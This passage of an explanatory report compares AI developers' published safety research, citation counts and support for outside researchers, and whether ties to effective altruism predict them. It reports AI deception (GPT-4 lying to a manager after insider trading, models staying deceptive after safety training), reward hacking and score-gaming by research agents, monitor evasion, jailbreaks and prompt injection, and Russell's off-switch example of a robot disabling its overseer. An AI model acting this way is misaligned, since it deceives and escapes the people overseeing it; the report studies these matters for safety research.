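| Anthropic | 46 | 76 or fewer | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 363 (Google) | 969 (with the rest of Google) | 69,453 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 76 or fewer | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 9 | 124 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Microsoft | No figure | 326 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Amazon | No figure | 194 | No figure | No figure |
| xAI | 0 | 76 or fewer | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind has more papers on it than every university. Safety makes up about 16% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

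Meta's figure is probably much too low. Strauss and colleagues took their papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, which had no papers from Anthropic and omits work that appears only on company websites. They added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from Meta's. ETO finds 124 safety articles from Meta, nearly twice the number of generative-AI papers of any kind that Strauss and colleagues find. Part of the difference arises because ETO gives each company full credit for joint papers and includes research on other kinds of AI. Even so, Strauss and colleagues can't establish that Meta publishes less than Anthropic or OpenAI without searching Meta's website too.

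A single omission can also change the citation totals substantially. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, one of the foundations of ChatGPT, seems to be missing from the data. It has about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

### Why the ranking changes

The three counts treat the same publication differently.

| Publication | Narrow count | Broad count | Strauss and colleagues' count |
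|---|---|---|---|
| A preprint on what happens inside a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A preprint on gender bias in a language model | No | Yes | Yes |
| An alignment study that appears only on Anthropic's website | Yes | No | Yes |
| An alignment study that appears only on Meta's website | Yes | No | No |
| A safety preprint with one company author and nineteen from universities | Usually not | One article | One-twentieth of a paper |

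Anthropic leads the narrow count, with Google DeepMind close behind. The broad count adds work on fairness, explainability and ordinary reliability, which every large software company has a use for, and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta gain a lot. It also excludes anything that exists only on a company website, including some of Anthropic's alignment research.

Starting the period in 2019 instead of 2023 also hurts Anthropic, because it did not exist until 2021. Giving full credit for joint papers favours companies whose staff often co-author papers led by others. Counting all of Google, instead of only its AI laboratory, adds a very large company's work to the high-tie side. The published totals don't show how much each change matters, but all except the last two make Anthropic look worse, and none makes it look better.

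The narrow count is more useful for testing whether ties to effective altruism predict safety output, because Microsoft's and Amazon's customers want fairness and reliability research whether or not those ties matter. The broad count does rule out the claim that companies with few ties to effective altruism neglect every kind of safety.

### What the totals leave out

A large company should publish more safety research than a small one even if it cares no more about safety. Stein-Perlman thinks a smaller laboratory deserves more credit for the same amount of safety research, but he didn't adjust for size because it is too hard to measure. As a rough guide to size, Strauss and colleagues found that Google published about fifteen times as many generative-AI papers as Anthropic, yet Google DeepMind has slightly fewer items on the narrow list. Anthropic therefore does far more work on extreme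 risks relative to its total research. The two counts cover different periods and use different methods, so dividing one by the other would not give a true percentage.

Adjusting for size would probably widen the gap between Anthropic and Meta, which has a large research operation. It would in principle help xAI, a young company that has published little research, but xAI's safety research total is zero and would remain zero after any adjustment.

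To account for size, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates what share of each company's publications concerns safety. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A statistical model then fitted a curve to each company's share over time. OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's was clearly falling. The study's author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was due mostly to its output around 2023.

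The safety share of Anthropic's research could have fallen even though its yearly total in the narrow count rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. For example, if a company publishes 7 safety papers out of 10 one year and 20 out of 40 two years later, its safety output nearly triples while its safety share drops from 70% to 50%. Anthropic had many more products to write about by 2025, but the study's author accepts that its safety share may not have fallen.

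A commenter also pointed out that the study's program did not read Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. The missing posts include a study of how one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data, and the results of Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other's models. Both date from 2025, so leaving such posts out makes the decline look steeper than it was. The author agreed to add the blog to a second version.

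The commenter who objected that so little frontier research is public added that companies are more willing to publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful. If that's right, safety makes up a larger share of a company's published research than of all the research it does. The commenter also disagreed with the author's expectation that successful capability research would be published after about six months.

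Companies may also hold back safety research. Google DeepMind's yearly total on the narrow list fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, which could mean that it did less safety research or that it allowed less to be published. Strauss and colleagues found that its published AI research fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024. They think it may have published less partly to protect its competitive position and partly because it shifted from pure research to building Gemini. Safety researchers at DeepMind also told the share study's author that resources and permission to publish were hard to get. The decline on the narrow list seems to have at least stopped, with seven items in the first five months of 2026.

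Finally, every item on these lists counts the same, whether it is a method that other companies adopt for training all their models or a short study that nobody follows up. In a post about Delaney and colleagues' IAPS study of safety research, Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude for this reason. He had planned to ask AI safety researchers to score each paper on his list, but gave up, largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers. He also doubts that people could learn much about a company's virtue from even a good measure of quality. In his view, the researchers deserve most of the credit, and the value of a company's output mainly shows whether good researchers want to work there.

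If good safety researchers choose Anthropic because of who already works there, ties to effective altruism may affect where safety research happens more than how much of it there is.

### Who made the yardstick?

The people who made the narrow list are close to the communities whose influence the list would help measure. Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. He based his list of papers partly on one by Oscar Delaney and Oliver Guest, and describes his as pickier and more focused on existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, which extended the list, has similar concerns.

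This could make the comparison circular. If people in and around effective altruism decide which topics count as extreme-risk research, companies that hire from the same circles will tend to work on those topics and use the same words for them. Their totals would then be high even if they did no more than Microsoft to prevent a catastrophe, and the apparent effect of ties to effective altruism would come from how the compilers defined safety output.

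The compilers' background could also affect which papers they find. They probably know Anthropic's researchers and read its blogs, but may never come across a relevant paper by an unfamiliar team at Meta. The list could then be lopsided even if the rule is fair.

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and concern about existential risk have drawn companies towards studying models in the laboratory and away from studying the harms that products cause in use. Only 4% of the company papers they examined dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Someone who expects AI to do the most damage in those areas would choose different topics for the list, and might well rank the companies differently.

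The best reply is that the list is supposed to measure research on extreme risks, so leaving out other research doesn't make it biased. The rule also selects work by what it might help to prevent, not by who wrote it or which community came up with the idea, and both Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have items on the list. Whether the research would prevent anything is a separate question, on which people who worry about extreme risks disagree. Some of the Institute's own reviewers question the value of interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention". One commenter on the share study thinks that none of the companies is doing safety work that could prevent human extinction.

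This reply doesn't account for papers that the compilers failed to find, but missed papers are unlikely to explain a gap this large. For Meta to match OpenAI, the compilers would have to have missed 19 items, about two-thirds of Meta's eligible work, and none of OpenAI's. This is possible, since they mostly ignored collaborations, but it would require a very uneven search. For xAI to match OpenAI, they would have to have missed 28 papers from a company that publishes little research of any kind.

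Stein-Perlman also doesn't seem inclined to flatter the high-tie developers. He gave Anthropic, the highest-scoring company on his scorecard, 27% overall, and called Google DeepMind's first safety framework "weak and unambitious". This is some evidence against favouritism, though he could be hard on every company and still prefer the topics that some of them study.

Strauss and colleagues' findings give the narrow list some independent support. The researchers are critics of the focus on existential risk and were funded by the Sloan, Omidyar and McGovern philanthropies. They used their own, wider definition and still found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more influence on safety research than any leading university. But their data provide little information about Meta, because they did not search its website, and none about Amazon or xAI. Alignment methods that made chatbots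 good enough to sell also attract citations, so citation counts partly measure commercial success.

On balance, the objection is a good reason not to use the narrow list to measure how responsible a company is, but a much weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more on extreme risks than Meta or xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to compare because nobody on either side of this argument has counted their extreme-risk papers in the same way. One fairer test would be to collect papers and website posts from all seven developers, remove the companies' names, and ask people with no connection to effective altruism to sort the texts under several definitions of safety.

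## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish, and with whom?

Much of the extreme-risk research from the high-tie developers starts from the fact that a language model's answers alone don't show why it gave them. A model learns from examples and feedback, so its developers have no list of rules to consult, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave badly elsewhere. Researchers at the three companies look inside models, try to improve how people supervise them and deliberately build models that misbehave. They also set up situations that encourage models to lie, and read the notes that models write while they work.

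### The main kinds of research

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and look for patterns that match ideas a person would recognise. Delaney and colleagues describe a study that found patterns for concepts such as deception and unsafe code. Strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changed the model's behaviour.

OpenAI has also tried to build models that are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero and each part connects to only a few others. The researchers then stripped away everything a model didn't need for a given task. The circuit that remained was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model of similar quality. When they instead removed only the circuit, the model did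 far worse at the task, which suggests that it had relied on that circuit. But the tasks were simple, so the method is a long way from explaining a frontier model.

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI models on work that people can't easily check. One approach has a model grade answers against a written set of principles, so people have to make fewer judgements. In another, called debate, two copies of a model argue and criticise each other's reasoning while a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in a 2018 paper. Christiano and Amodei had both advised Open Philanthropy. Researchers have also used a weak model to supervise a stronger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

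Researchers create a "model organism" by giving a fairly simple model a dangerous trait, then test whether a proposed remedy removes it. In a 2024 experiment, models that had learned to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training.

Tests for deception put an ordinary model in a situation where lying would help it. In one, GPT-4 played a stock trader told to make money within the law. It traded on an insider tip and then gave its manager a made-up reason for the trade.

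Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might work. Each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so to reason for longer a model has to write something down and read it back. Models that cheat often say so in their chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

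The notes could become less useful if developers train models to make the notes look good, or switch to models that reason in numbers instead of words. Some harmful acts may need little reasoning anyway. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way to notice a decline, by having a language model grade the notes for legibility and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning they contain).

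### How the mix has changed

In a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues categorised 80 papers that the three companies published from January 2022 to July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of them, interpretability for 24%, robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Only one paper was about model organisms. The review left out Meta and Microsoft, so it cannot show whether this mix was specific to developers with many ties to effective altruism.

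The largest category also had the clearest commercial use. Its best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers people prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful.

The interpretability figure is probably too low. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's post about the review, *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the review had missed about half of his company's interpretability work, and listed five papers and two blog posts. Delaney replied that most of the papers hadn't turned up in a keyword search of titles or on the company's website, and declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently.

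Adding all seven items would raise interpretability's share to about 30%. It would also weaken the review's suggestion that the focus on interpretability might come from Anthropic's own values and history. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers mentioned in the review's text (its table counts 19). With Conmy's additions, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together would have about as many as Anthropic, though a wider search might also find more from Anthropic.

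No later review seems to have repeated this analysis, so the changes since mid-2024 are known only roughly. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to study model organisms, because the publicity might alarm people and the findings could invite regulation or lawsuits. But by 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed model organisms among the topics on which staff at all three companies mentor junior researchers. Research on monitoring models' written reasoning has probably grown too. The review treated it as one of several approaches to honest AI, a category with three papers, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model after the period the review covered.

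Model organisms are hard to sell, so the companies' interest in them fits the idea that their staff care about the risk for its own sake. But a company whose models act for customers will also lose business if the models deceive them.

### Three recent studies

Anthropic has begun to hand some safety research to its own models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open-weight model for about half an hour and receive a score. It never saw the test questions, and the rules barred it from copying a stronger model's behaviour.

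On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even a single test.

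For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on an extra test hidden from the agents. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which monitoring detected cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

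*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the greater danger is in research that is hard to score. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that existing tests can measure, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

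*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) examines whether good behaviour learned in one setting spreads to others. Earlier research had found that bad behaviour can spread this way. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The OpenAI team generated conversations that called for 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health and law. It then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one on OpenAI's standard data and the other on that data with 5% replaced by the new conversations.

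The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter trial, a model whose replacement data came only from conversations about health still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. Some of the 53 tests are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison.

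Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made interpretability part of a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes their probes, small classifiers that use Gemini's activations to detect whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every request.

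The simplest earlier kind of probe averaged its score over the whole input, so a short malicious request in a long input had little effect on the score. It missed 99% of the attacks the team hid in very long inputs. The team's preferred probe scores each run of ten tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. Sending the most doubtful 8% or so of cases to a full language model seemed to reduce errors further, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

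The probe did much worse against disguised attacks, missing 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt. They set the probe's threshold to suit a product with many innocent users, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse.

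A company with no interest in effective altruism could have good reasons to pay for any of these studies. OpenAI's training also improved its model's answers about health, and Google's probes make a misuse filter much cheaper to run. Anthropic's ten failures include false claims and leaks of personal data, which customers dislike whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Three examples cannot represent everything the companies publish, but they show that research on extreme risks often has commercial uses. If Meta and xAI do little of this research, a lack of business reasons would not fully explain it.

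### Who else does the work?

Two of the three studies have no outside co-authors. The OpenAI paper has eight authors, all of whom work at OpenAI. The probe paper has seven, including Conmy, all of whom work at Google DeepMind. The Anthropic paper has three authors, including one from the University of California, Berkeley, and one who came through Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers.

The paper on monitoring written reasoning has 41 authors, including 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Another six work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which both study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, have two each. METR, the Center for AI Safety, the AI Futures Project, Scale AI, the start-up Magic and the University of Montreal have one each, and one author works at both the non-profit Truthful AI and Berkeley.

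Meta and Amazon also have one author each. Amazon's is David Luan, the former OpenAI vice-president. Microsoft and xAI have none, although Dan Hendrycks, who signed for the Center for AI Safety, was still advising xAI three months earlier.

The Center for AI Safety has the clearest financial link to effective altruism, since most of its money came through Open Philanthropy in 2023. The paper lists its authors' employers but not who funds them, so it doesn't show how much the other non-profits depend on the same money. The British government funds the largest group of outside authors. The authors signed as individuals, so the two from Meta and Amazon don't commit either company to the paper's recommendations.

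People in this network often contribute to several projects. Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, signed for the UK institute. Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, the two authors from Apollo, had also helped run the insider-trading test on GPT-4.

Even the papers without outside co-authors rely on other groups' work. OpenAI tested its model with MASK, a measure of lying under pressure built by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Chen and colleagues also cite MASK as an example of a public test for deception. The finding about insecure code that prompted OpenAI's study came from a team that included Owain Evans of Truthful AI. Google DeepMind compared its probes with a design that Anthropic researchers proposed.

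The three companies' safety programmes are therefore not independent. An idea that starts in one place can lead to papers at all three, so their high totals are weaker evidence than three separate successes would be. But the tests and papers are public, so Meta and xAI could use them too, and lack of access would not explain why they produce less.

The network does not include everyone at these companies. A member of OpenAI's alignment team wrote in *Announcing*, a post introducing the company's alignment blog, that most OpenAI researchers are not on LessWrong, the forum where many rationalists and effective altruists discuss AI. The author had found more safety research at OpenAI than expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog.

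Some of the most useful work may happen outside the companies. In the discussion where Conmy criticised the review, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the total amount of outside safety research was competitive with the companies' own and had probably produced more progress. Greenblatt is not a neutral judge, because he works for one of the outside groups, but if he is right, the companies' papers are only part of what the network produces.

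### Support for outside researchers

Companies can also support other people's safety research through mentoring, money and special access to models. The Future of Life Institute found much more of this support at the developers with many ties to effective altruism than at Meta or xAI.

| Developer | Mentoring | Grants and credits | Special access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four-month paid fellowship; MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits for using its models | A very few partners that test models before release |
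| OpenAI | MATS, jointly with Anthropic | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project (2026); up to $1,000 in credits | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | MATS | A reported fund of $5–15 million a year | Possible for researchers who receive grants |
| Meta | None found | None found | Outside evaluators tested versions of Muse Spark before release |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
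| Microsoft | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Amazon | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The Google DeepMind figure needs confirmation because the Institute took it from another organisation's directory of grants, not from Google. OpenAI's $7.5 million, which is easier to trace, goes to a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created. The credits are small by comparison. At the $150 an hour Anthropic paid the human researchers in its study, $1,000 would pay for less than seven hours of their time.

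The mentoring column is weak evidence that ties to effective altruism lead to more support. This report counts mentoring in MATS as a tie, so developers with many ties will tend to do well on mentoring by definition. The joint programme with Anthropic also gives OpenAI a current mentoring tie that the earlier table of ties omits. Grants and model access don't have this problem, and the contrast with Meta and xAI is as clear on grants as it is on mentoring.

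Microsoft and Amazon, marked "not assessed", may still give some support. Both sell cloud computing and could offer researchers free computing time fairly cheaply. A fair comparison would have to separate such general help for universities from support for work on extreme risks.

The table also gives too little credit for open-weight models. The Institute treats open weights as a form of deep access when it assesses Chinese developers such as Alibaba, but its entry for Meta mentions only the testing of Muse Spark. Such models can be useful even to Anthropic, whose agents trained a model from Meta or Microsoft for four of the ten failures in its study. An outside team could repeat those experiments on the same models but could not do the same with Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private.

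## What safety research do Meta and xAI publish?

Meta publishes a fair amount of safety research, most of it on security, moderation and the quality of its models' answers, while xAI publishes almost none. This is the opposite of what one would expect from their leaders' views. For years Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, while Elon Musk has warned about it since at least 2014.

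### Meta's nine papers

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with nine papers on extreme risks but gives only the number for each year, not the titles. Meta released Llama Guard, a filter for harmful conversations, and the first version of CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests, in December 2023. The Institute counts no Meta papers for that year, so neither is among the nine.

The second and third versions of CyberSecEval are good candidates for the five papers from 2024, because they test whether a model could help with a cyberattack. *Rainbow Teaming* is another candidate, and describes a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to find many different ways to make a model misbehave.

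The one paper from 2025 almost certainly appeared in the first half of the year, since the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) already included one. It could be LlamaFirewall, a set of defences for AI agents that Meta published that May. The three papers from early 2026 are harder to identify. Meta's long safety report on its Muse Spark model could be one of them if the Institute's staff treated it as research rather than as a model card, which their rule excludes.

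The two editions of the index also give different totals for earlier years. Between editions, Anthropic's total for 2023 fell from 12 to 7 and OpenAI's total for 2024 rose from 7 to 12, while Meta's total for 2024 stayed at five. A revision of five papers would matter much more for a company with nine papers than for one with 46.

### Security and moderation

Llama Guard and CyberSecEval were the first parts of Purple Llama, Meta's collection of free tools for making AI applications safer. Llama Guard is a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and developers can use it as a filter for public chatbots. Meta's researchers trained it on about 14,000 examples labelled under six categories, such as violence, weapons and self-harm. Developers can change the categories without retraining the model, because the categories are part of the instructions it receives.

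The first CyberSecEval tested whether a model writes insecure code and whether it agrees to help with an attack. For the first test, the researchers searched open-source programs for common security mistakes. They gave a model the lines just before each mistake, then used 189 automatic rules to check whether its continuation was insecure. Seven models from Meta and OpenAI wrote insecure code in about 30% of cases, and those that were better at coding tended to do so more often. The models also complied with 53% of requests to help with attacks.

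In *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Hariharan, Majid and colleagues call the tests a useful contribution to a young field but criticise how they detect insecure code. Pattern-matching rules can flag a line that is harmless in context, or miss a flaw that depends on several parts of a program. Meta's researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 96% of the code their rules flagged was insecure, but the rules missed about a fifth of the insecure code.

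Later versions of the suite are closer to extreme-risk research. According to a course page called *Research frontier*, the suite includes tests of autonomous hacking and of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For the third version, 62 Meta employees, half of them security specialists, tried to break into practice computers with and without help from Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The model's help made no statistically significant difference, but a study of only 62 people could have missed a modest benefit to attackers.

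LlamaFirewall protects agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they act on their users' behalf. One part looks for jailbreaks and hidden instructions in what the agent reads. Another, AlignmentCheck, uses a second model to check the agent's reasoning for whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. A third scans any code the agent writes. On a public test of agents under attack, the first two parts together cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to under 2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

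AlignmentCheck resembles the monitoring of written reasoning that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind recommend. Meta built it to catch agents that an outsider had hijacked, while those researchers worry more about models that develop bad aims of their own. A monitor that detects when an agent has stopped serving its user could help with both problems.

### Models that grade themselves

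Meta has also done influential work on models that judge answers, including their own. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan, Jason Weston and colleagues at Meta and New York University first trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 conversations written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five.

The model then produced its own training data. It received a new prompt, wrote four answers and graded each one. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and the researchers trained the model on several thousand such pairs to prefer the better answer. They used a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

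loss = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*₁) / *π*₀(*y*₁) ) − log( *π*(*y*₂) / *π*₀(*y*₂) ) ] )

Here *y*₁ is the better answer and *y*₂ the worse one. *π* is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and *π*₀ is that probability before this round of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the model makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers then repeated the process, with the improved model writing and grading a new set of answers.

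In a standard comparison, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before it trained on its own grades, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. But the answers more than doubled in length, and the AI judge in this comparison tends to favour long answers, so some of the gain may not reflect better quality. The model also got better at grading, and its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues left safety tests for later work.

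The research addresses the problem of scalable oversight, but its solution removes people from most of the process, and a model that grades itself can reinforce its own mistakes. Meta took the approach further in two 2024 follow-ups. One had a model also grade its own grading, and the other trained a model to judge without any human rankings.

The Future of Life Institute's rule would probably exclude all three papers as research on capabilities. Delaney and colleagues might have included them, since their review counted work on improving human feedback. Adding these three, plus Llama Guard and the first CyberSecEval, to Meta's nine papers would bring its total to 14 at most, half of OpenAI's 28.

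### Who does safety work at Meta?

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked on problems such as fairness, in November 2023 and moved most of its members to groups building generative AI. Its research lab, FAIR, has lasted longer but has lost influence. LeCun founded it in 2013, and it never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, according to Fortune (2025). When its head, Joelle Pineau, and several others left in 2025, LeCun called this a "new beginning" and said the lab was not dying.

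That June, Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI businesses and projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Fortune (2025) reported. He chose Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, to lead it. LeCun left at the end of the year to start his own company.

Much of Meta's current safety expertise came with Wang. Summer Yue, formerly Scale AI's head of research, joined in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety. She had spent six years at Google DeepMind, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) credits a team for preparedness, red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) and alignment, along with an AI security team. The report's contact is Nathaniel Li, first author of a 2024 paper on a test of knowledge useful for making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li wrote it with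 researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, including Dan Hendrycks, xAI's adviser.

Meta still uses work by its new staff's former colleagues. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta ran PropensityBench, which researchers at Scale AI and the university developed, before releasing Muse Spark. Meta still has few ties to effective altruism, but its safety staff now belong partly to the network that also supplies tests to OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta is a less independent comparison than it was in 2023.

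Meta added more security researchers in June 2026 by hiring the founders of Virtue AI, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems, and members of their team. One founder, Dawn Song, had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* urging governments to prepare for extreme risks from AI. The memo announcing the hires, quoted in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), had a more commercial emphasis. It said safety was "foundational" as Meta shipped products to billions of people and built more capable agents.

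Meta's *AI Research Scientist*, an advertisement for its Safety Alignment team, has the same emphasis. Recruits are to develop and test new alignment methods so that Meta can pursue its most ambitious capabilities while keeping its users safe. Meta already uses one such method to train Muse Spark. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes training the model on the reasons behind safety rules as well as the rules, so that it can handle situations the rules don't cover. The announcement includes no experiment comparing the new method with the old one, so other researchers cannot learn much from it.

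The Future of Life Institute noted in 2026 that Meta had begun to engage with existential risk, but found no strategy for dealing with it and gave the company an F for existential safety. The highest grade in this category was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI received.

### The case that the danger is overstated

LeCun doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, so he saw no urgency. He also thought people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans seek power because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S."

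Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who later joined the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, answered the 2019 article with a small example. In it, a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and someone may switch it off first, with probability *p*. If the robot leaves that person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. The robot therefore does better by disabling the person whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no drive to dominate and no survival instinct.

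LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. With a penalty *c* for harming people, disabling the person brings a reward of 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone if *c* is greater than *p*. Russell argued that year in his book *Human Compatible* that a much more intelligent machine could get around any prohibition people write. The robot in the example could lock the door to the room that contains the off switch, which harms nobody and so incurs no penalty.

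LeCun expected engineers to find such gaps and fix them, as they do with other machines and legislators do with laws. That works if the early failures are small and people can still correct the system afterwards. Russell and others doubt that people would get the chance to correct a system that has a strong reason to avoid it. If LeCun is right, nine papers on extreme risks may be enough for a company like Meta.

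Zuckerberg's argument was mainly about who should have the technology. In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models are safer because many people can examine them and no single company controls them. He also expected that if AI were widely available, large organisations could use it to keep smaller malicious users in check.

Outside researchers have used Meta's Llama models in many safety experiments, which supports part of this argument. Whether the claim about malicious users holds depends on the kind of attack. Someone defending a computer network can find and repair weaknesses with the same model an attacker uses. A better model does much less to protect a city from a new virus, because producing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

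Open release also makes safeguards easy to remove. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, as it could one that runs only on its own computers. *AI labs can boost external safety research* accepts that past releases seem to have done no harm but expects open release to become dangerous as models improve. Its greater concern was that Meta assessed risks poorly and had no plan to make releases depend on the results.

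Zuckerberg qualified his position in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* treats this as a possible move away from open release, and Meta has since kept some models closed. The change could reflect real worry about risk, but Meta also has a commercial reason not to give away its best model, since it is spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI.

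### xAI's missing papers

The Future of Life Institute looked for safety papers from xAI for its 2025 and 2026 reports and found none. In the 2025 report, it noted that Hendrycks publishes safety research, but not formally for xAI. His papers therefore count as the Center for AI Safety's work, even though he was advising xAI when he wrote some of them.

xAI did have safety staff. Norman Mu, who led its work on safety training, had earlier helped to create HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, with researchers at Hendrycks's centre. When he left, he listed his team's achievements as the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training for Grok. All of this was work on xAI's policies and products, and none of it required a research paper.

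Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who left within a few weeks. A former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org at xAI" (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). A former employee also said the company had let its safety team go and that little safety review remained. Another said Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*).

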